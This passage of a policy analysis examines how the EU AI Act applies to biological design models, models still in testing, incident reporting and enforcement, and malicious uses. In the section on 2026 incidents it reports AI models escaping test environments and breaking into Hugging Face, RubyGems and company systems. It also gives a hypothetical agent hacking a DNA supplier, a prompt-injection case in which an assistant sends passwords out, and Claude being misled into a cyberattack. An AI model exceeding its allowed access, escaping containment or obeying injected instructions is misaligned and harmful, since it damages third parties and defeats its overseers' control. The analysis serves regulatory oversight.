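The duty to test for biological risk applies only to systemic-risk models, so classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model would not be enough to require testing. The large ESM3 model was trained with about a ninth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk class, so it would probably enter that class only if the Commission designated it. Under Annex XIII's criteria, its biological inputs and outputs would support designation, though its modest training compute would count against it.

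Deciding which models to compare ESM3 with is harder. It cannot do most of what a leading chatbot can, so it would not rank among the most advanced models overall. Qureshi and colleagues instead cite its standing as a frontier model for protein design. Annex XIII partly supports this approach, because the entry that mentions biological sequences also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. This suggests that the Commission could compare protein models with each other. But ESM3 dates from 2024, and its provider could argue that newer models had overtaken it, as the provider of an older chatbot could.

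Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably alongside new guidelines. They also discuss amending Article 51 and using export or biotechnology law. Designating the open model would not affect the copies people already have, but it could still require the provider to assess the risk.

### The case for leaving them out

How much biological models help an attacker is even less certain than how much chatbots do. Peppin and colleagues, whose review found no immediate biological risk from the AI models of 2024, also considered biological tools. In Qureshi and colleagues' summary, they judged the tools highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and said that few robust models exist for assessing that risk. The fluorescent protein experiment gives the sceptics some support. The team needed laboratory work and two rounds of designs to get a bright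 protein, and brightness is easy to measure. Someone trying to make a pathogen worse would need to test properties that are far harder and more dangerous to measure.

The open version of ESM3 is also a weaker example of a dangerous model than its availability suggests. Before training it, Hayes and colleagues removed sequences specific to viruses, sequences from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins, and the 14% of function keywords linked to viruses and toxins. They then tested how well the model's predictions of the effects of mutations matched laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 would be a perfect match. The filtered model scored 0.17 on viral proteins and 0.45 on other proteins, compared with 0.28 and 0.46 for a comparable unfiltered model. On viruses, it also did worse than EVMutation, an older statistical method that does not use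 deep learning.

Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss this filtering, although it bears directly on how much help the open model could give. Filtering reduces the danger without eliminating it, since users can train an open model further on their own data. It also shows that a developer can make a downloadable model less useful for work on viruses with little effect on its other uses. The developers also invited outside experts to review the risks, and the reviewers unanimously favoured release. The developers took all these steps voluntarily, which supports the view that responsible developers don't need the Act, but a less careful developer could skip every step without breaking it.

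Many people who build biological models work at universities and research institutes, which may have no compliance staff. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, although Hopkins argues that ESM3's large version and many future models fall outside that exemption because they have commercial uses. The duties also apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and it is unclear whether a university that posts weights online for free is doing so. The Commission seems reluctant to burden these groups. It raised the general-purpose threshold from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23, partly because its smaller example models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

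Hopkins answers that the Act's tiers would confine the strictest duties to the most powerful models, and that the research exemption would protect academic work. Both would reduce the burden of covering biological models, but they would also limit the benefit. A downloaded model works equally well for an attacker whether a company or a university trained it. The more broadly the Commission interprets the research exemption, the less difference it makes whether biological models count as general-purpose.

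These models also have substantial benefits to protect. Biohub lists research that used earlier models in the ESM family, including work on improving antibodies and predicting which human mutations cause disease. In one project, the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an ESM model to the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus. Biohub reports that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Biohub has an incentive to choose flattering examples, but this one also shows why the models are difficult to regulate. Hopkins considers the ability to predict how a virus will evolve dangerous, yet public health agencies need it for early warning. A rule that required developers to remove all viral data would make both uses harder, whereas a duty to assess the risk before release would still allow a decision about who should have access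 to the unfiltered version.

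## Do the rules reach models still in testing, and are they being enforced?

The AI Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, but a model can cause harm before then. Developers run new models in-house while testing them, and some are never released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, 2025). The European Commission maintains that its rules already apply during this period. Lawyers are less sure, and a series of accidents in 2026 made the disagreement matter in practice.

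### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. The models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

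*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had already escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model found information online and guessed login details, apparently treating the companies' systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic has reported similar incidents.

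All of these were computer security failures, but the same provisions would govern a biological accident during testing. The Commission's response is the best available evidence of how it interprets those provisions.

### When the duties begin

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Article 2(1)). It excludes research, testing and development before that point (Article 2(8)), and Recital 97 indicates that a provider's duties for a general-purpose model start when it places the model on the market. Taken alone, these provisions leave a model in testing outside the Act.

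The Commission relies instead on the duty of providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle. Under its guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. The Commission told Soares that the duties last from then until the model's retirement. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will exceed 10^25 FLOP can also apply before the run starts, which could be months before the model is ready to sell.

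The two positions are compatible if the company later releases the model. Suppose a company starts training a model in January, begins testing it in April and releases it in July. On the Commission's reading, the company should have been assessing risks since January, and failing to do so in April would be a breach. But if the company abandons the model in June, it can argue that it never placed the model on the market and so never had any duties. In April, nobody knows whether the model will be released. Early notification helps because the Commission then knows which models to ask about, but a company that never intended to sell a model could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission either.

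Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model under test. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Those concepts fit an AI model less well than a toaster, because a model that can connect to other people's computers could harm outsiders while it is still being tested.

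Gori also draws a comparison with the Product Liability Directive, an EU law that lets manufacturers argue in their defence that a product left their control without their consent. The same argument from a developer whose model escaped would be a weak defence against a charge under Article 55. The developer chose the test, the model's tools and the barriers around it, so whether it took adequate precautions would matter much more than whether it wanted the model to escape.

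The guidelines may also bring many test models within the Act, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. If a company sells a chatbot and is testing an experimental version from the same run, the experimental version is part of a model already on the market. The company could therefore have to meet the full duties for a version it calls "internal-only". This doesn't apply when the test model comes from a new pre-training run, as the most advanced models sometimes do.

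### Models that never leave the company

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had set out the legal argument in detail before the incidents. It has three steps:

1. The Act applies to AI *systems* when a provider puts them into service, which includes supplying them for the provider's own use in the EU.
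2. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has placed the model on the market.
3. Developers nearly always use their in-house models as part of a system, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work such as writing and running code.

If all three steps hold, a company that gives its staff an AI research assistant has placed the underlying model on the market without selling it to anyone. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weaker, narrower models but exempt those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and more dangerous.

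The Commission's guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that trains or checks a commercial chatbot could well be essential to providing it, but one used only to summarise staff meetings probably would not be.

There are good objections to both routes. Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are inessential to outside customers and do not affect people's rights, so the company would argue that its use was inessential. The second step of Pistillo's argument depends on a recital, and a recital cannot create a duty by itself. "Own use in the Union" also may not cover a model running in California for Californian engineers. Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign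 systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when an American company shares research results with its European staff. But that provision refers to systems, so the argument must rely on Recital 97 again to cover the model.

The exemption for scientific research covers only models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, which Pistillo contrasts with research aimed at a product. To distinguish the two, Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which regulates laboratory research more lightly if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model that researchers build only to study deception would be exempt, while a model that helps design the developer's next commercial release would not.

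Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, so size is an unreliable test. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery made out of curiosity can end up in a product a year later. For example, a company might train a model without virology data to see what it could still work out. This would look like science, but the company might later decide to sell a model trained the same way.

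Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers in-house models, which seems right. The argument that it does is reasonable but relies on several contestable steps, and legislators could have stated the rule in one sentence. California did so in Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models.

This uncertainty probably matters less for biological misuse than for hacking. The models in the 2026 incidents reached outside systems although nobody had told them to leave the test. Biological misuse, as people usually imagine it, requires a person with bad intentions and access to the model, and only staff and perhaps a few outside testers can use an in-house model. The main routes to harm would be a malicious employee or a thief. Theft is more serious because in-house models are often a company's most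 capable.

A restricted release is different from in-house use. If a company supplies a model to a few approved laboratories in the EU as part of its business, even for free, it has placed the model on the market. But a company that clearly excludes the EU from distribution can stay outside the Act. That would keep European customers from using the model but do little to protect Europeans from a pathogen made elsewhere with its help.

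### Which incidents a provider must report

The European Commission's *Recital 115* page explains that the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office applies when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" supports the Commission's position that events during testing can count.

An event must also be serious. Article 3(49) of the Act limits serious incidents to those that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

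- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which makes its coverage of hacking clearer than the Act's.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI did disclose to the AI Office, was reportable. They warn that future incidents may not be. The definition in Article 3(49) helps explain why. It lists kinds of harm, so whether a company must report a failure can depend on how well its accidental victim was protected. At Hugging Face, the models compromised another company's infrastructure, which is a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense and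 may also have harmed property or exposed personal data. If the same models had escaped the same test and tried the same attack, but Hugging Face had stopped them with better passwords, OpenAI's containment would have failed just as badly, yet the failure might have caused none of the listed harms.

The May incident is harder to assess. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident. This suggests that the Commission considers at least some escapes during testing reportable, even though the models had not yet been released. It is less clear why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other. The company may have neglected a plain duty, which would be an enforcement problem, or it may have believed that the May events fell short of the definition, which would suggest that the law is vague.

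Official guidance does little to settle such cases. The Commission published a reporting template for systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Near misses appear in the template only as supporting information about an incident that is already reportable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) discusses serious incidents at greater length, but it covers only high-risk systems. It lists early warning as one aim of reporting, but a rule that requires reports only after harm has occurred is poorly suited to that aim.

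*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries to inform the design of an American system for AI. It considers how regulators can combine mandatory reports above a threshold with voluntary channels, and how they can learn from near misses. The EU requires reports above a threshold, but has no complementary legal duty to report near misses.

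### A biological near miss

The table shows how these rules would apply to five hypothetical events involving a systemic-risk model whose provider has signed the Code, assuming the Commission is right to apply the duties during testing.

| Event | Would the provider have to report a serious incident? |
|---|---|
| An internal evaluation finds that the model can give a beginner a workable plan for making a known pathogen | Probably not, because nobody has suffered harm |
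| An AI agent under test orders dangerous DNA from a real supplier, which refuses the order | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The agent breaks into the supplier's computers to get the order approved | Probably, because of the break-in |
| Someone steals the model's weights | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A participant in a laboratory study follows the model's advice and becomes seriously ill | Yes, if the advice contributed to the illness |

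The second and third events carry a similar biological danger, but the provider would have to report only the third, because of the hacking.

The first event, a dangerous evaluation result, is the most likely of the five, because the tests are meant to find such results. The provider has to use the result in its risk assessment and describe it in the Model Report that goes to the AI Office around the time of release. But if the provider finds the result in March and releases the model in September, the AI Office may not hear of it for six months. If the provider decides the model is too dangerous to release, the AI Office may never hear of it, even though the weights are still on the company's servers and competitors may be about to train something similar.

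Requiring an incident report for every alarming test result would have drawbacks. Companies run many biological tests, and a small regulator could not examine each report. A company that had to report everything it found might also test less thoroughly. The reports would be sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. Requiring reports only for results that cross one of the risk tiers a company sets for itself would avoid most of these problems, although the company could set its tiers high.

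Waiting for harm is also more dangerous in biology than in computer security. The victim of a hack may find traces in its logs within hours and can often restore its systems. If someone used a model to help make an infectious agent, doctors might take weeks to notice anything unusual, and investigators might never learn that a model was used, let alone which one. A duty to report within 10 days of a death would then be of little use.

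### What the Commission has done since August

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission adopted an implementing regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, that sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work. It entered into force on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it covers the technical means of access, the selection of independent experts and the provider's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. The law firm CMS noted that the draft allowed the Commission to demand access to a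 model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Access to the weights would matter for biological testing, because an evaluator could then measure what the model can do without its refusals or outer filters.

The Commission used its powers for the first time on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Soares reports that the safety questions covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. The last two apply directly to biological misuse, although the Commission did not single it out in these accounts. Virkkunen also said the Commission was ready to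 take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The Commission's language sharpened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, though a recall would depend on this.

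By mid-October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November it sent both companies more questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not publicly announced a fine, an order to restrict a model or a formal evaluation of one.

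Four months is a short time to build a case against a large company. The Commission needs facts before it can order anything, the provider has a right to respond, and a court could overturn a hasty decision. The Commission also said beforehand that it would try dialogue first. Critics worry more about whether it has the staff and political will to go further.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. By late September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That is little more than one person for each company that received the first requests, and the unit has to cover hacking, loss of control and manipulation as well as weapons. Outside contractors, including the FAR.AI-led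 consortium on CBRN risks, will add expertise, but civil servants still have to decide what to ask for, judge the answers and defend the Commission's decisions.

The newspaper also attributed slow implementation to budget limits and fears about competitiveness. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers but must give the AI Office more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

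### Missing powers and unused ones

Benifei is largely right about models that companies have released. If the Commission suspected that a systemic-risk model on the EU market gave dangerous help with pathogens, it could demand the provider's test results, run its own tests, require stronger safeguards, and restrict the model if those safeguards failed. It could do all of this without a new law, and the incidents in testing do not cast doubt on that.

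The law is weaker before release. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are ways of taking a product off the market, so they achieve little against a model that is not on it. The Commission would have to rely on its power to require risk reduction, and the provider could reply that the Act does not yet apply. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin told Soares that market restrictions can also fail after release, because a provider can announce that it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit thinks regulators should clarify what preventive measures they can require, and suggests cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. This would be more useful than a recall for an agent that might order biological materials during a test.

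Another shortcoming of the law is that it doesn't require companies to report near misses. The Commission can partly compensate by asking for them. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, and it could similarly ask them for dangerous biological results from internal tests. But it would have to know when to ask, and a company outside the Act's scope could refuse.

Other weaknesses come from powers the Commission has not visibly used. In an open letter that Uuk described in November, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to check what providers declare, such as their compute use and evaluation results. Biological risk is a good place to start checking, since providers choose most of their own tests and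 the Commission has already hired specialists who can design independent ones.

The Commission could use OpenAI's missed report to enforce a duty it already believes applies. The incident took place in May 2026, when the duty to report was binding but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI might argue that any penalty would be retroactive. The Commission could respond that the failure to report continued after 2 August, when it could impose fines. OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover models in testing. If the case reached the EU's courts, their ruling could settle that question for every provider, including one that finds a biological danger in a model it has not released.

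## Which other harmful uses of AI does the Act leave out?

The AI Act treats several dangers briefly or not at all, including biological weapons. It excludes military, scientific and personal uses, and it leaves other harms to older laws that already make them crimes. Whether an omission leaves people unprotected depends on what other laws require and who must comply with them.

### Nine kinds of malicious use

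*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, is the broadest test of the Act against deliberate misuse. It defines malicious use as using AI with the intent to cause harm, which excludes accidents, and it also leaves out attacks on AI systems themselves. The analysis identifies nine kinds of malicious use from the work of AI safety organisations, policy reports, academic research and reported incidents, and compares each with the Act's provisions. It finds that the Act does not directly cover four of them, partially covers another four and extensively covers one.

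The table gives these ratings beside the law as it stands in December 2026.

| Malicious use | Rating | What the AI Act contains | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No direct coverage | Duties for systemic-risk models | International conventions, criminal law, EU export rules |
| AI agents released with destructive goals | No direct coverage | Duties for systemic-risk models; human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027 | Criminal law, if the agent commits a crime for its user |
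| Autonomous weapons and military use | No direct coverage | Excluded, unless the system also has a civilian purpose | International humanitarian law |
| Concentration of power | No direct coverage | Limits on some state uses, such as predictive policing | Digital Markets Act, in part |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Partial | Ban on harmful manipulation; labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Digital Services Act |
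| Fake and abusive content | Partial | Labels; since 2 December 2026, bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Directives 2024/1385 (violence against women) and 2011/93 (child sexual abuse) |
| Fraud and scams | Partial | Labels; the manipulation ban may apply to scam chatbots | Criminal law |
| Cyberattack | Partial | Duties for systemic-risk models; security of high-risk systems | EU law against cyberattacks, Cyber Resilience Act |
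| State surveillance and oppression | Extensive | Bans on social scoring, some predictive policing and some biometric identification | Data protection law |

The totals depend on how the analysis divides the risks. If it had counted social scoring, predictive policing and biometric identification separately, the Act would have received three "extensive" ratings instead of one.

The ratings also understate what the Act's rules on models cover. Signatories of the Code of Practice must assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control as routinely as CBRN risk. Elcano rates cyberattacks as partly covered and biological weapons as not directly covered, although the same duties apply to both.

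The study's purpose helps explain the low ratings, since it was to assess whether the Act could serve as a model for other countries. A country that copied only the AI Act would not get the EU's criminal law or its rules for online platforms, so anything the EU leaves to those laws counts as a gap. Elcano accepts that relying on those other laws is sensible within the EU. For people in Europe, the last column of the table matters as much as the third.

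An earlier assessment, *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), was also critical of the Act. It used different categories, examining 12 mainly political risks, and concluded that the Act needed adjustments, partly because of its exceptions for open-source models.

### The new ban on intimate images

Elcano's rating for fake and abusive content is out of date. When Elcano ran its test, the Act did little about AI-made intimate images beyond requiring labels, which are easy to remove and do not help the person in the picture. The Digital Omnibus has since banned AI systems that make such images without consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material.

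The Commission had not proposed this ban. The Council introduced it in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament included a similar one, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Non-consensual nude images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, had caused a global outcry, according to the Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*.

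The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits a provider from supplying a system intended to make this material. It also prohibits supplying a system built for another purpose if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material on purpose.

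The part of the ban concerning adults covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons. It also leaves out non-sexual fake images that damage a reputation and voice impersonation for blackmail. "Partial" is therefore still a fair rating for the whole category, although the Act now bans two of its worst forms.

Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the new ban took effect. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites did not close voluntarily when the ban began.

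The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but criticises legislators for rushing the ban through the Omnibus instead of using the Act's own review procedure. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited in the EU.

### The written exclusions

The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or public bodies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Recital 24 in the text published by the Council of the European Union, legislators excluded military and defence uses because defence policy is subject to public international law, which they considered a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. They excluded national security uses because national security is the sole responsibility of member states under the EU treaties.

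What matters is the purpose, whoever the user is. Suppose a company makes software that recognises people in drone footage:

- If the company sells it only to armies, for military use, the Act does not apply.
- If an army lends it to the police for ordinary police work, the police must make sure that it complies.
- If the company markets it for both military and police use, the company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside the Act.
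- If an army buys a version made for civilian rescue teams, the army's military use is outside the Act as well.

The Act's national security exclusion may be narrower than it looks. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that EU law can still apply when a national security measure imposes duties on private companies, and that the EU's Court of Justice can review the measure. A future ruling could bring the exclusion into line with the Court's case law on this point. Until then, a company that supplies a security service may struggle to tell which rules apply.

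The Act excludes AI for scientific research to protect freedom of science. Recital 25 limits this exclusion to AI developed and put into service solely for research, so if a virologist plans an experiment with a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's provider keeps all its duties. The Act separately excludes testing before release, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

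The Act exempts individuals from the duties of a "deployer" (its term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system) when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Elcano justifies this exclusion on the grounds that most of the harmful things a person might do with AI are already illegal, and that checking whether private users obeyed the Act would require surveillance on a huge scale.

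Someone who asks a chatbot at home how to poison a relative may therefore be committing a crime without breaching the AI Act. The Act deals with this person only through the provider's duties. Some of those duties depend on whether the misuse was "reasonably foreseeable", and Elcano warns that companies will take advantage of the phrase. It cites OpenAI's argument in court that the company was not responsible for a user's self-harm because the user had misused ChatGPT in unintended or unforeseeable ways.

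### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. If a company develops one exclusively for armed forces, the AI Act requires nothing of the company or the army. By contrast, from December 2027 the Act will require risk management, logging and human oversight for software that sorts job applications.

Even if legislators removed the military exclusion, the Act might still impose few requirements on autonomous weapons, because neither its bans nor its list of high-risk uses mentions weapons. Legislators would have to write specific rules for such weapons, in an area that the EU treaties leave largely to member states.

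International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does apply, whatever weapon an army uses. It requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions before attacking. A state also remains responsible for the weapons it deploys. But this law governs conduct in war and creates nothing like the Act's system of technical documents, outside assessors and inspectors. After an unlawful attack, investigators may also find it hard to establish who decided what. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes this problem for autonomous cyber operations, and the problem seems at least as serious for weapons that kill.

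A supplier's contract may set further limits on how its models are used. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount how the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI had a military contract within hours. If European governments buy the same models, the suppliers' restrictions could also change under pressure from Washington.

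The Act does not require independent scrutiny of an AI weapon's design and testing before anyone uses it. The exclusion is deliberate, but critics can reasonably call it a gap as well, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions leaves each state to judge its own weapons.

### AI-enabled cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into organisations' computers. The attackers told the model that it was doing legitimate security work. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, Claude then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the operation, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and extracting data.

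The AI Act addresses AI-assisted cyberattacks mainly through the providers of systemic-risk models, who have the same duties for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. The Act's security requirements for high-risk systems are meant to stop attackers from manipulating those systems. They would protect a hospital's diagnostic software from a hacker, but they do not address a hacker who uses a chatbot to attack the hospital.

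Other EU laws cover much of the cyber misuse that the Act leaves out. Breaking into a computer is a crime with or without AI. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which should leave attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. Better defences still help against the strongest models. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

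Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that EU rules focus too much on model developers and too little on the organisations that use AI agents. Their example is an office assistant that reads a company's emails, its internal documents and the open web. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the assistant treats it as part of its task, and it sends passwords to an outside server. The attacker doesn't have to break into the network, because the assistant already has permission to read the files and send messages.

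Such an assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so the company using it would have few duties under the AI Act. Testing before sale also has limited value, since the assistant's behaviour changes with the tools and data it can reach. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations to restrict what agents can access, record what they do and be able to suspend them. They also want oversight of the services that attackers need, such as cloud computing, hosting and payments.

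Limits on office assistants would help against prompt injection but would have done little to stop the Chinese group, which used Claude as its own tool. For that kind of attack, the main gaps concern models outside the systemic-risk class, open-weight models that attackers run themselves, and state hackers whom European courts are unlikely to reach.

### Persuasion by chatbots

The AI Act has more rules on persuasion than on the other two uses. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, whether by using manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the recitals, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial and can build up over time. The provider does not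 need to have intended it.

A companion app that told lonely users it would "die" unless they kept paying could well break this ban. So could a chatbot that won a pensioner's trust to take their savings. The Act may therefore do more about fraud than Elcano suggests.

The ban is much less likely to apply to persuasion that is effective and personal but not clearly deceptive. For example, a chatbot might learn from months of conversation that a user worries about crime, and use this to argue for a political candidate. It discloses that it is an AI and makes no false statements. A regulator would struggle to show that it had impaired the user's ability to choose, or that the user had suffered significant harm. If an operator ran the same chatbot for a million voters, it could have a large effect on an election even if no single voter had a good complaint.

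The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to addressing this problem because it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to society. Under the Omnibus, those assessments are the starting point for supervising an AI system that is part of such a service or qualifies as one. But a small companion app, or a chatbot that an operator runs through a messaging service, may not be large enough for these duties to apply. The Code of Practice's provisions on harmful manipulation apply to systemic-risk models, but a chatbot may not need such a model to be persuasive.

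Elcano also doubts that disclosure protects people, citing recent cases of suicide and murder among chatbot users who had been told they were talking to a machine. These cases are good evidence that a label is not enough to prevent harm, but weaker evidence about malicious use as the study defines it, because nobody appears to have built those chatbots to hurt their users.

### Does the criminal law already do the job?

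The Act's defenders answer most of these complaints by pointing out that fraud, hacking and making biological weapons were crimes long before chatbots existed. They argue that a second law against the same acts would give companies more paperwork without banning anything new. According to Elcano, legislators designed the Act to address risks that existing law did not cover and to avoid duplicating rules.

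Its reply is that AI changes the calculation a criminal makes. A crime is worth committing, in crude financial terms, if the expected gain is positive:

expected gain = B − C − (p × S)

Here B is the income from the crime, C is the cost of carrying it out, p is the chance of being caught and S is the cost of the punishment to the criminal. Suppose a scam would bring in €12,000 and take €10,000 worth of work, with a 5% chance of being caught and a punishment as bad as losing €100,000. The expected gain is 12,000 − 10,000 − 5,000, a loss of €3,000, so a calculating criminal would not attempt it. If AI cuts the cost of the work to €2,000, the expected gain becomes €5,000. The law and the police have not changed, but the police would now have to catch more than 10% of such criminals to make the scam unprofitable.

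The figures are invented, but the direction is plausible. Digital Watch Observatory's *Ten cybersecurity predictions for 2026 from experts* reports that experts expect AI to speed up existing attack techniques and reduce attackers' costs more than it creates new threats. Punishment matters even less to people who do not expect it, such as hackers working for a foreign state, or who do not care about it, such as terrorists prepared to die. Cost and difficulty hold these people back, and AI reduces both.

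This weakens the defence but does not show that every crime needs a matching rule in the AI Act. A duty on providers could make a commercial chatbot less useful to fraudsters, but it works only if providers obey it, and the people behind WormGPT, a model made for criminals, are unlikely to. Raising the chance of being caught might reduce fraud more than another duty on lawful companies would, and better security might do more than such a duty to reduce hacking.

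The ban on intimate images is the clearest case of legislators acting against a harmful use of AI that existing law may already cover. In the recitals to the European Union's Omnibus, they acknowledge that the same conduct may already be a crime and remind member states not to punish anyone twice for it. They adopted the ban anyway because it also binds the company that supplies the tool, whereas a prosecutor usually has to find the person who made the picture. A general-purpose chatbot must now have reasonable safeguards against making such pictures, whatever the size of the model behind it. A comparable duty to prevent it from writing malware or phishing emails applies only if that model is in the systemic-risk class.

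## What could the Commission change without a new law?

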